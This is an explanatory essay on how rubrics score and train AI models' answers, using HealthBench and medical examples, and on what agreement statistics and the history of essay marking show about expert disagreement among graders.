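# Expert disagreement and what it means for rubric-based rewards and evaluations

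## How rubrics grade AI answers and train models

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a piece of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where rubrics were meant to turn an examiner's unspoken sense of quality into explicit rules that other examiners could apply in the same way. AI researchers now use rubrics to grade what language models write in medicine, law and finance, and developers have begun to train models on the resulting scores. Both uses depend on experts' judgment of what a good answer contains, and experts sometimes disagree.

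Code can grade some answers without a rubric, for example by running a program's tests or checking the result of a sum. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, has progressed fastest on such tasks. A patient's question about a symptom, however, can have many good replies. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that comparing each reply with a single reference answer penalises replies that are merely different.

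When there is no answer key, developers can also ask people which of two replies is better and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. This takes many comparisons, and the choices don't include people's reasons, so the reward model may pick up incidental features such as length or formatting. Another option is to ask a language model for a mark out of ten. A rubric takes more work than a single mark, but it breaks the judgment into small questions that a reader can inspect one at a time.

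### From criteria to a score

A criterion is one requirement in the rubric. The grader's decision on whether an answer meets it is called a verdict, and in AI work the verdict is usually yes or no. Each criterion has a weight, which is the number of points it adds or subtracts when the answer meets it. The rubric author writes the criteria and sets the weights, and the grader applies them to an answer. Different people often fill these two roles, and a language model may fill either one. A language model that grades answers is called an automated judge.

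The score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the points available from the positive criteria alone. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets it out as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $v_j$ is the verdict, 1 for met and 0 for not met. An answer scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one. The division puts questions with long and short rubrics on the same scale.

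Suppose a 54-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight since he climbed the stairs half an hour ago, and asks whether it could be heartburn. A physician writes a rubric with four criteria and 20 positive points in total. There are two answers to grade. Answer A tells him in two sentences to call an ambulance now, because tightness that lasts this long can come from the heart. Answer B takes several paragraphs to explain that heartburn and a heart attack can feel alike, list the warning signs, call heartburn the most likely cause, suggest an antacid, and tell him to call an ambulance if the pain gets worse.

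| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to seek emergency care | +10 | met | not met |
| Names warning signs, such as pain in the arm or jaw, sweating or breathlessness | +6 | not met | met |
| Explains that heartburn and a heart attack can feel alike | +4 | not met | met |
| Says the pain is probably heartburn | −8 | not met | met |
| Points | | 10 | 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 |
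| Score (points ÷ 20) | | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The negative criterion is "met" when the answer contains the fault. The grader here decided that "call an ambulance if it gets worse" does not count as telling the patient to seek emergency care.

Scores can fall below zero. A reply that offered only the false reassurance would get −8/20, or −0.40. HealthBench, described below, keeps negative scores for single conversations and limits only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, instead sets any answer's negative score to zero, as does *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence. The harmful reply would then get the same score as a blank one.

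### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on expert disagreement in rubric grading comes from one benchmark, HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by models, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for grading these replies, with weights from −10 to +10. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark and compares it with HealthBench, reports that the median HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria.

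The grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. It receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and returns true or false, so a reply with 11 criteria takes 11 calls. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all report HealthBench results in the documents that accompany their models. A lab's headline score for medical competence may therefore be an average of tens of thousands of verdicts, each on a criterion that a physician chose to include.

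### From a score to a reward

Training uses the same arithmetic for another purpose. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several answers to one prompt. The automated judge scores each of them against the rubric. What the policy then learns from is how each answer did relative to the others, a quantity known as the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean score of the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how widely they spread. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far the policy may move in one step. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

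Suppose the policy answers the chest-pain question four times, producing A, B and two new answers, C and D. C earns 10 points, a score of 0.50, because it lists the warning signs and explains the resemblance to heartburn but doesn't tell the man what to do. D tells him to call an ambulance and explains the resemblance, which earns 14 points, a score of 0.70. The four scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.218, so D gets an advantage of (0.70 − 0.45)/0.218 = +1.15, A and C get +0.23 each, and B gets −1.61. Training then makes the policy more likely to give answers like D, slightly more likely to give answers like A and C, and less likely to give answers like B.

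Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. If the judge had marked all four answers a tenth higher, every advantage would be the same. If all four had received the same score, every advantage would be zero and, as *RePO* (2025) observes, the prompt would contribute almost nothing to learning. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when the answers score almost alike, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for questions that a model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With rubric scores, a small gap, perhaps due to one doubtful verdict, can therefore change the policy as much as a large one.

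Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI applied this procedure to rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many in science. OpenAI's GPT-4o, not physicians, wrote the medical rubrics, and its o3-mini wrote the science rubrics. Both models worked from a reference answer to each prompt, which served as a substitute for expert guidance. Each criterion was labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt for GPT-4o-mini to judge.

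The team tried two ways of combining the criteria into a score. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the sum of all the weights. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfalls are worded positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns points by avoiding the fault. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall, and models trained with it outscored models trained on a rating given without a rubric. However, nobody can look up how the judge weighted the criteria.

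One of their medical rubrics turns a professional choice into a scoring rule. The prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric awards five points, its highest weight, for "about 150". A clinician who favoured a different starting dose would lose those points, however well they defended it.

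Rubric rewards are also used to train leading models. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and rubric-guided training data for those that are not. The model being trained also acts as the judge, and training improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek cites the need for only a small set of human annotations as an advantage, but it probably also means that a few annotators' standards are applied to a very large number of answers.

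### Where experts can disagree

Grading with a rubric involves four expert judgments: which criteria to include, how much weight to give each, whether an answer meets a criterion, and whether the total reflects the answer's quality. The chest-pain example is small enough to show how disagreement affects each one.

If a rubric author saw no need to penalise the guess about heartburn and left out the negative criterion, B would score 10/20, the same as A. If another author added a criterion awarding five points for mentioning aspirin, the denominator would rise to 25 and A's score would drop from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the answer hadn't changed.

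Two physicians may also agree on all four criteria but disagree about how much each one matters. Halving the two heaviest weights, to +5 for emergency care and −4 for the reassurance, reverses the ranking, with A scoring 5/15, or 0.33, and B scoring 6/15, or 0.40. In Gumus's template, a fabricated source loses six points, while the correct direction and size of a treatment's effect together earn five, so a single invented reference more than cancels the credit for the main finding. Zheng and colleagues counted all criteria equally, which is also a choice of weights, and they acknowledge that it ignores how much more dangerous some errors are than others.

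Graders can disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when the criterion is written down. Here, they could disagree about whether B's "call an ambulance if it gets worse" tells the patient to seek emergency care. A grader who thinks it does adds ten points to B, raising its score from 0.10 to 0.60, above A's 0.50. In training, this verdict also affects the other answers. The four scores are now 0.50, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of 0.083. B's advantage rises from −1.61 to +0.30, while that of A and C falls from +0.23 to −0.90. Training therefore makes the policy less likely to produce answers like A, which sends the man straight to hospital.

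A and C have the same total score, 0.50, but only A tells a man with a possible heart attack what to do. A physician could accept every criterion, weight and verdict here and still say that the two answers are far from equal. The formula allows the tie because it is compensatory, meaning that points from anywhere in the rubric make up for points missing elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues object to averages over criteria for this reason, as they can reward scattered partial correctness in an answer that omits a key safety check. Their own measure gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of a case's 30 criteria. Meeting a few easy criteria therefore earns nothing, but an answer can still reach the threshold without meeting the most important criterion.

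The threshold of ten comes from practising doctors. Physicians at leading Chinese hospitals wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them. The average answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven language models, graded by GPT-5.1, met between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full benchmark. The graders and the sets of cases differ, so the doctors' and models' scores are not directly comparable. The physicians' low score may mean that their answers lacked things patients need, or that the rubrics ask for a completeness that a working doctor would not think necessary.

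## What agreement statistics measure

It is easy to count how often two physicians disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, but harder to say whether that count is high. To check HealthBench's automated judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the physicians marked the criterion met in 77.0% of the verdicts and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so raw agreement, the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict, was about 77.5%.

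### Agreement beyond chance

Graders who never read the replies could also agree often. Suppose two of them mark criteria as met at random, each 77% of the time. Both would choose "met" on 0.77² = 59.3% of cases and "not met" on 0.23² = 5.3%, and they would agree on 64.6% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the agreement that chance leaves open the graders actually reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

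Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. The physicians achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The calculation above uses one pooled pass rate for all graders, so it is strictly Scott's pi. Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own pass rate. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives both formulas. When one grader is more lenient, Cohen's kappa can be slightly higher for the same raw agreement. If one physician passed 87% of cases and the other 67%, with raw agreement still at 77.5%, chance agreement would fall to 62.6% and Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.40.

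Fleiss' kappa extends the pooled calculation to three or more graders per case, who needn't be the same people each time. It measures how often two graders picked at random from a case's panel agree, again beyond chance. If $m_i$ of the $n$ graders mark case $i$ as met, the share of agreeing pairs is

$$P_i = \frac{m_i(m_i-1) + (n-m_i)(n-m_i-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

When three graders split two to one, one of the three pairs of graders agrees, so $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all cases replaces $p_o$ in the kappa formula.

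Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between graders' values for the same case, and $D_e$ is the average difference between values drawn at random from the whole data set. With yes/no verdicts, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0, so the HealthBench figures give 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36 again. With numerical scores, researchers usually square the differences, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Alpha is useful when some graders skipped some cases or the ratings aren't yes/no, because the same formula covers any number of graders and many kinds of scale.

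### When most criteria are met

Kappa depends heavily on the pass rate, the share of verdicts that are "met". In the table, raw agreement stays at 77.5% and only the pass rate changes. The last column shows AC1, an alternative to kappa by the statistician Kilem Gwet.

| Share of verdicts "met" | Chance agreement in kappa | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 77% | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
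| 85% | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 88% | 0.79 | −0.07 | 0.71 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It matters for rubrics because, as Gumus notes, answers meet most criteria most of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same effect among automated judges, which in some cases gave mostly the same verdicts even though their chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative.

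Gwet's remedy is a different estimate of chance. He assumes that graders guess only when they are unsure how to classify a case, so lucky agreement should be rarer than kappa supposes. If $q$ is the share of verdicts that are "met",

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2q(1-q)}{1 - 2q(1-q)}$$

The chance term in AC1 is 0.5 when verdicts split evenly and shrinks as one verdict becomes more common. For the HealthBench figures, it is 0.354, which gives an AC1 of 0.65.

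*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) gives an extreme example. Two clinicians assessed ten patients for dependent personality disorder. They agreed that nine didn't have it, and only one of them diagnosed the tenth. Raw agreement was 90%, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The paper, which Gwet co-authored, recommends AC1 as the more stable measure. The medical benchmark *LiveMedBench* (2026) adopted AC1 for physicians' ratings for the same reason.

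Kappa's zero is reasonable in one respect, though. The two clinicians never agreed that anyone had the disorder, so their agreement is no evidence that they could recognise it. AC1 can also be well above zero when graders ignore the answers. If two graders each marked 77% of criteria as met at random, their AC1 would be 0.45 and their kappa would be 0. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values can't be compared, and that the usual verbal labels for kappa don't apply to AC1.

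For rubrics, it helps to measure agreement on each verdict separately. In every 100 pairs of HealthBench verdicts, both physicians marked the criterion as met in about 66 and as not met in about 12, and they split on the remaining 22 or 23. When one physician marked a criterion met, the other agreed about 85% of the time, compared with only about 51% when one marked it not met. Raw agreement and AC1 are high mainly because of the 85% figure, and kappa is low because of the 51% figure. A criterion that every answer meets can't separate good answers from bad ones, so agreement about failures deserves more attention than its small share of the verdicts suggests.

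### Leniency and ranking

For scores, as opposed to single verdicts, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of an overall mean, the answer's own deviation from the mean, the grader's constant bias and whatever is left over. If these last three parts have variances $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$, there are two versions of the ICC:

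$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2}$$

The absolute-agreement version measures whether graders give the same scores. The consistency version leaves out each grader's constant bias and measures whether graders put the answers in the same order and the same distance apart.

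Suppose one grader gives five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, and a stricter one gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. They rank the answers identically, and the consistency ICC is 1 because the gap between them is always two points. The variance between answers is 2.5 and the variance due to leniency is 2, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. Alpha is only 0.40. The squared difference between the graders is 4 on every answer, and the average squared difference between any two of the ten scores is 6.67, so alpha is 1 − 4/6.67. If the gap widens to four points, the absolute-agreement ICC drops to 0.24 and alpha to −0.20, although the ranking stays the same.

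A negative alpha therefore doesn't have to mean that graders rank answers in opposite ways. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) report an alpha of −0.203 and an ICC of 0.087 for three psychiatrists who rated how clearly AI replies stated their own limits. They take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, others scored low. But the most lenient psychiatrist scored on average 1.69 points higher than the strictest on a five-point scale, and a gap of that size can push alpha below zero by itself. Leniency is only part of the explanation, because the strictest psychiatrist also gave 92% of the replies the same score and so hardly ranked them.

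The gap's effect depends on how the scores are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that, for ratings in general, constant differences have little effect on choosing the highest and lowest items but matter when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. In group-relative training, a constant gap cancels out as long as one grader scores the whole group. In a benchmark, it raises or lowers the headline score. Researchers can check for a constant gap by reporting a rank correlation beside alpha, as *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, does for its automated judges. The two measures were nearly identical there, so differences in leniency couldn't explain the judges' low agreement on some metrics.

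### Three kinds of noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between professional judgments and divide it by source. With the chest-pain rubric from the previous section, a physician who marks fewer criteria as met than colleagues do, whatever the case, contributes level noise. Pattern noise comes from a physician who is about average overall but refuses to count "call an ambulance if the pain gets worse" as emergency advice when the heart might be involved. Occasion noise occurs if a physician accepts that sentence in the morning and rejects it in the afternoon.

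Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. Researchers have several graders apply several criteria to several cases, then divide the total variance among graders, criteria, cases and their combinations. Level noise is the variance between graders' averages, and pattern noise is the variance from graders' interactions with cases and criteria. Separating occasion noise from pattern noise requires the same person to grade the same case more than once, which most studies don't do.

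Borgohain and Mariathas applied the method to the HealthBench verdicts. Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance and differences between criteria for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. They treat this remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise combined, which they couldn't separate because no physician graded the same case twice.

Some of the residual isn't noise, however. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the residual also includes real differences between replies that plainly meet a criterion and replies that plainly don't. The rate of splits allows a rough correction. If two yes/no verdicts differ on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.1125, or about 62% of their total variance of 0.181. Subtracting level noise leaves about 60% for pattern and occasion noise. Roughly a fifth of the total variance reflects real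 differences between cases. Even after this correction, physicians' reactions to particular cases matter far more than their general leniency.

Borgohain and Mariathas call the share of variance due to the graders, 2.4%, a physician ICC. A low value is good here. The name can mislead because ICC more commonly means the share due to the things being graded, which should be high. They compare their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another study, but the two figures don't measure the same thing.

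The method also helps with planning. If several graders score several AI systems on the same questions, the error that can disturb the ranking of the systems is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sq}^2}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma_{sg}^2}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma_{sqg,e}^2}{n_q n_g}$$

where $n_q$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of questions and graders. The term $\sigma_{sq}^2$ covers systems that do better on some questions than on others, $\sigma_{sg}^2$ covers graders who favour particular systems, and the last term covers everything else. More questions shrink the outer two terms but leave the middle one untouched. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this argument about automated judges, and the algebra is the same for physicians. If three physicians share a taste for one system's long, careful replies, a thousand more questions won't remove its effect. More graders will, provided that they don't all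 have the same taste. (The Spearman–Brown formula, which a later section uses, predicts the gain from averaging over more graders.)

An agreement coefficient covers only the kinds of variation that the study allowed. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated ratings of learners' English. When one model scored the same texts five times with one prompt, alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94. When other suitable models and prompts were counted as sources of error, the reliability of a single score fell to 0.74. Similarly, close agreement among three physicians from one hospital does not show that physicians elsewhere would agree with them.

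### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often translate coefficients into words such as "fair" or "substantial". The best-known labels are those that Landis and Koch proposed in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), a paper on statistical methods that used a single example from clinical diagnosis. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide. Fleiss offered a coarser scale for kappa. Cicchetti's scale, which Jafari and colleagues use for the ICC, comes from guidelines for judging psychological tests. Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. The HealthBench value of 0.36 gets quite different labels from them:

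| Scale | Bands | Label for 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | below 0 poor; to 0.20 slight; to 0.40 fair; to 0.60 moderate; to 0.80 substantial; above that almost perfect | fair |
| Fleiss | below 0.40 poor; to 0.75 intermediate to good; above that excellent | poor |
| Cicchetti | below 0.40 poor; to 0.59 fair; to 0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent | poor |
| Krippendorff | below 0.667 unreliable; to 0.80 for tentative conclusions only; 0.80 and above reliable | unreliable |

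None of these scales is based on a calculation of how much harm a given level of disagreement does. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching page, says that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. A coefficient of 0.36 might be tolerable if a benchmark averages thousands of verdicts to compare two very different models, but it would be worrying if one verdict decided whether a model's reply reached a patient.

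### Reliability and validity

All these coefficients measure reliability, the extent to which graders agree with one another. They do not measure validity, the extent to which scores reflect what they are supposed to measure, here the quality of an answer. Graders who scored answers by counting words would agree perfectly, but their scores would not be a valid measure of the quality of medical advice.

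In his simulation, Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the model ratings but not the human ones. The averaged model scores still correlated at 0.88 with the average human score and met the usual standards for agreement. The bias appeared only when he checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. It also inflated the reliability estimate, because score differences caused by the models' shared preference counted as real differences between texts. Physicians can also share a preference, such as one for thoroughness, and high agreement among them wouldn't reveal it.

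Low agreement is harder to interpret because it may reflect errors or different standards among physicians. If the disagreements were random errors around one true level of quality, a single grader with a reliability of 0.36 could correlate with that quality at no more than √0.36, or 0.6, and averaging over more graders would bring the scores closer to it. But if physicians hold different standards, an average may match nobody's view of a good answer. Repeated grading can show whether a physician's departure from colleagues is stable, but researchers need to know the physician's reasons to tell whether it is a mistake or a different standard.

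## What essay marking showed about rubrics

The longest-running research on disagreement between graders comes from schools and universities. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott asked 200 American high-school teachers to mark the same two English papers. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) summarises the results. Among the 142 replies that Starch and Elliott analysed, the highest and lowest percentage marks were 37 points apart for one paper and 44 for the other. Twenty-two teachers failed a paper that the student's own teacher had passed. Whether a school's pass mark was 70 or 75 made little difference to the marks.

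The range is a crude measure because it depends only on the two most extreme markers and tends to widen as more people take part. Having only two papers also makes it hard to separate level noise from pattern noise.

Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise in other subjects. They expected closer agreement in mathematics, but the marks varied even more widely (Meadows and Billington, 2005, *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*). One reason they suggested was that some teachers took the script's poor appearance into account and others ignored it. *What We Know About Grading* reports that teachers disagreed about the answer to a single mathematics question about as much as about the whole examination, and that marks for a history examination varied even more. Apparently, teachers could disagree about how many marks a flawed solution deserved even when they had a correct one to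 compare it with.

University markers also disagreed. Gibbs (2024), in *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement*, recalls a review by Roy Cox from more than 40 years earlier. In some of the studies Cox reviewed, the marker's identity explained more of the variance in marks than the student's did, which implies an absolute-agreement ICC below 0.5. In Gibbs's own studies, several people marked each final-year project report, and their marks for most reports varied by one or two degree classes.

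### Five schools of thought

To find out what readers value in an essay, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers sort 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades, without giving them any criteria. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31. Differences in leniency don't affect a correlation, so the low figure means that the readers ranked the papers differently.

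The researchers then used factor analysis on the correlations between readers to find groups whose grades matched each other more closely than they matched everyone else's. Readers in such a group probably have a preference in common. The researchers found five groups, which they called schools of thought. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the qualities that they drew from the readers' grades and comments: ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour (roughly, personal style). A paper with an original argument and bad spelling could get a high grade from a reader who cared most about ideas and a low one from a reader who cared most about mechanics, and neither would have made a mistake.

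The five schools explain only part of the disagreement. More than half of the variability in grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences, which Diederich and colleagues counted together. The rest included substantial agreement about general merit. The schools did not simply match the readers' professions either. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so lawyers, for example, did not share their own standard of good writing. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found a similar pattern among 20 readers of 38 essays, with one large general factor and three weak groups, but they warned that the groups could be due to chance.

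### What rubrics and training changed

Jonsson and Svingby published a review of research on rubrics in 2007. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite it in *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers grade AI-written legal work, as evidence that graders with rubrics can reach high agreement. Drawing on the review, they explain that a rubric focuses graders' attention on fewer dimensions. *A review of rubric use in higher education* also concludes that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, but it recommends more rigorous methods and more attention to validity.

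Markers with an analytic rubric score each criterion separately, while those with a holistic rubric give one overall mark. In a comparison adapted partly from Jonsson and Svingby, the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) says that analytic rubrics are often more accurate for individual students. Holistic ones are thought to be easier and cheaper for large-scale assessments, where only the results for a whole population matter. Gunjal and colleagues tried two similar approaches in training. Explicit aggregation scores each criterion separately and combines the scores, while implicit aggregation produces one overall score.

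Brimi's own experiment shows that a list of criteria doesn't produce agreement by itself. A school district in Tennessee trained its ninth- and tenth-grade English teachers for two days, with shorter follow-up sessions, to assess writing by seven traits: ideas, organisation, voice, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions and presentation. Brimi then gave 90 of them the same student essay, which argued that abortion should be illegal, and asked each to build a 100-point rubric from the traits. The 73 who returned a mark out of 100 gave marks from 50 to 96, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. This 46-point range is slightly wider than either range from 1912, although there were half as many markers. In letter grades, the essay received 10 As, 18 Bs, 30 Cs, 9 Ds and 6 Fs.

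These teachers used the same criteria names but chose their own weights and levels, so the experiment is a better test of a shared vocabulary than of a shared rubric. One teacher gave 9 out of 14 points for traits she had rated "effective", although 64% was a failing mark in the district. Others objected to the essay's use of "you". Brimi acknowledges that views on abortion may have swayed some marks, and not everyone built the rubric as asked.

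Examination boards control much more than the vocabulary. A 1922 letter to *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* attributes one board's consistent marking to readers who had the same instructions and had worked together for several days "under the eyes of vigilant chiefs". The board also read papers near the pass mark twice. Boards today typically have markers practise on sample scripts that senior examiners have already marked. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, an article from the examinations group Cambridge Assessment, describes a hierarchy in which the principal examiner's marking counts as correct and team leaders support and monitor the junior markers. The board evaluates the juniors by how closely their marks match what the principal examiner would have given.

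Some boards also use double marking, in which two people mark each script. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (2007) cites a finding by Lucas in 1971 that the second marker brings the largest gain in reliability and that further markers add less. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this pattern:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reliability of one marker, $k$ is the number of markers and $\rho_k$ is the reliability of their average. If $\rho$ is 0.31, the median correlation from 1961, reliability rises to 0.47 with two markers, 0.57 with three, 0.64 with four and 0.80 with nine. The formula assumes that new markers come from the same pool as the existing ones.

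When two markers differ by more than a set amount, a senior examiner may decide the mark, a practice called adjudication. The candidate gets a single result, but it is mostly the senior examiner's judgment. Agreement figures calculated after adjudication also overstate how much the markers agreed on their own.

Agreement between human essay markers is still modest in recent data. To get a human baseline for automated judges, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the raters of ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, with one another. On a given criterion, a rater chose the same level as the rounded average of the other raters 51.4% of the time. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights disagreements by the squared gap between ratings, was 0.50. This was comparatively high, since kappa ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 in the five other data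 sets for which they calculated this baseline, which cover dialogue and long answers to questions.

### How experienced markers use criteria

Agreement figures can't show whether markers follow the rubric. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while they marked two of their students' assignments. Almost all reached an overall judgment first, and none added up marks for separate elements. Typically, a lecturer noticed features of the work and placed it in a grade band. Some then settled on a mark at once, while others checked the band and refined it. Lecturers mostly used the written criteria at this late stage. One had thought throughout an essay that it deserved an upper second, the second-highest class, and consulted the faculty's grid only to check whether it might be a first.

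Six of the 12 lecturers used written criteria or grade descriptions while marking. Four had none to hand, and two had them but didn't use them to decide the grade. Five of the six who used them were teacher educators, who work in a field where inspections are frequent and criteria-based assessment is customary. Only one lecturer looked over the criteria before starting.

Lecturers who consulted the criteria while reading tended to check whether an element was present, not how good it was. One put double ticks in the margin for points the criteria mentioned, but also gave credit for a paragraph on a topic the criteria left out. Another thought the published requirement for an upper second was too low. The yes/no verdicts in AI rubrics also record whether something is present, so they may capture the part of a marker's work that is easiest to write down.

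Eight of the lecturers judged work partly by comparing it with other students' work. After reading the second assignment, one decided that the mark for the first had been too low and changed the marks to widen the gap. Bloxham and colleagues note that asking for two assignments may have encouraged comparison, but markers' reliance on it is also the basis for methods in which they decide only which of two essays is better. The lecturers were volunteers, half of them from teacher education, and the study did not measure how much they agreed.

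In *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues had 24 experienced British markers in four disciplines name their own criteria. The interviews used a version of the repertory grid, a technique that draws out the characteristics people use to tell things apart. The markers differed in which criteria they chose, how they ranked them and how they scored students' work on them. A written rubric can set the criteria and their ranking, but markers still decide the scores, and they may work backwards from an overall impression. This is a form of the halo effect, which makes the scores for separate criteria agree more than the work justifies. Yang and colleagues list it among the known weaknesses of rubric scoring.

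### Agreement and narrower standards

If rubrics raise agreement by limiting what markers attend to, markers may agree partly because they ignore some of what matters. Brimi describes a study by Kahn in which 15 high-school teachers wrote a shared rubric and swapped papers so that nobody graded their own students. Kahn objected that the rubric measured whether students could write in a rigid five-paragraph form more than whether their ideas were persuasive. High agreement wouldn't reveal this fault, or show that the principal examiner overlooks something if the board has trained the other markers to overlook it too.

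Some critics trace the problem to the 1961 study. According to Haswell, Bob Broad charged that it "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. Diederich later turned its factors into a weighted scale with eight criteria, which researchers used for more than two decades. Haswell once made a similar criticism, but now argues that Diederich meant the scale as a common vocabulary for teachers to resolve their differences, rather than as a device for scoring each paper. Diederich and colleagues did write that they were not seeking a high degree of unanimity, although they hoped their work would be a step towards closer agreement.

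The best argument for a narrower standard is fairness to students. The student whose paper 22 teachers failed in 1912 passed because of who the teacher was. Brimi points out that such luck can decide who gets a scholarship where scholarships depend on grades. With a public rubric, students know in advance what counts, and anyone who thinks it leaves out something important can object, which they can't do when a marker's preferences are unstated.

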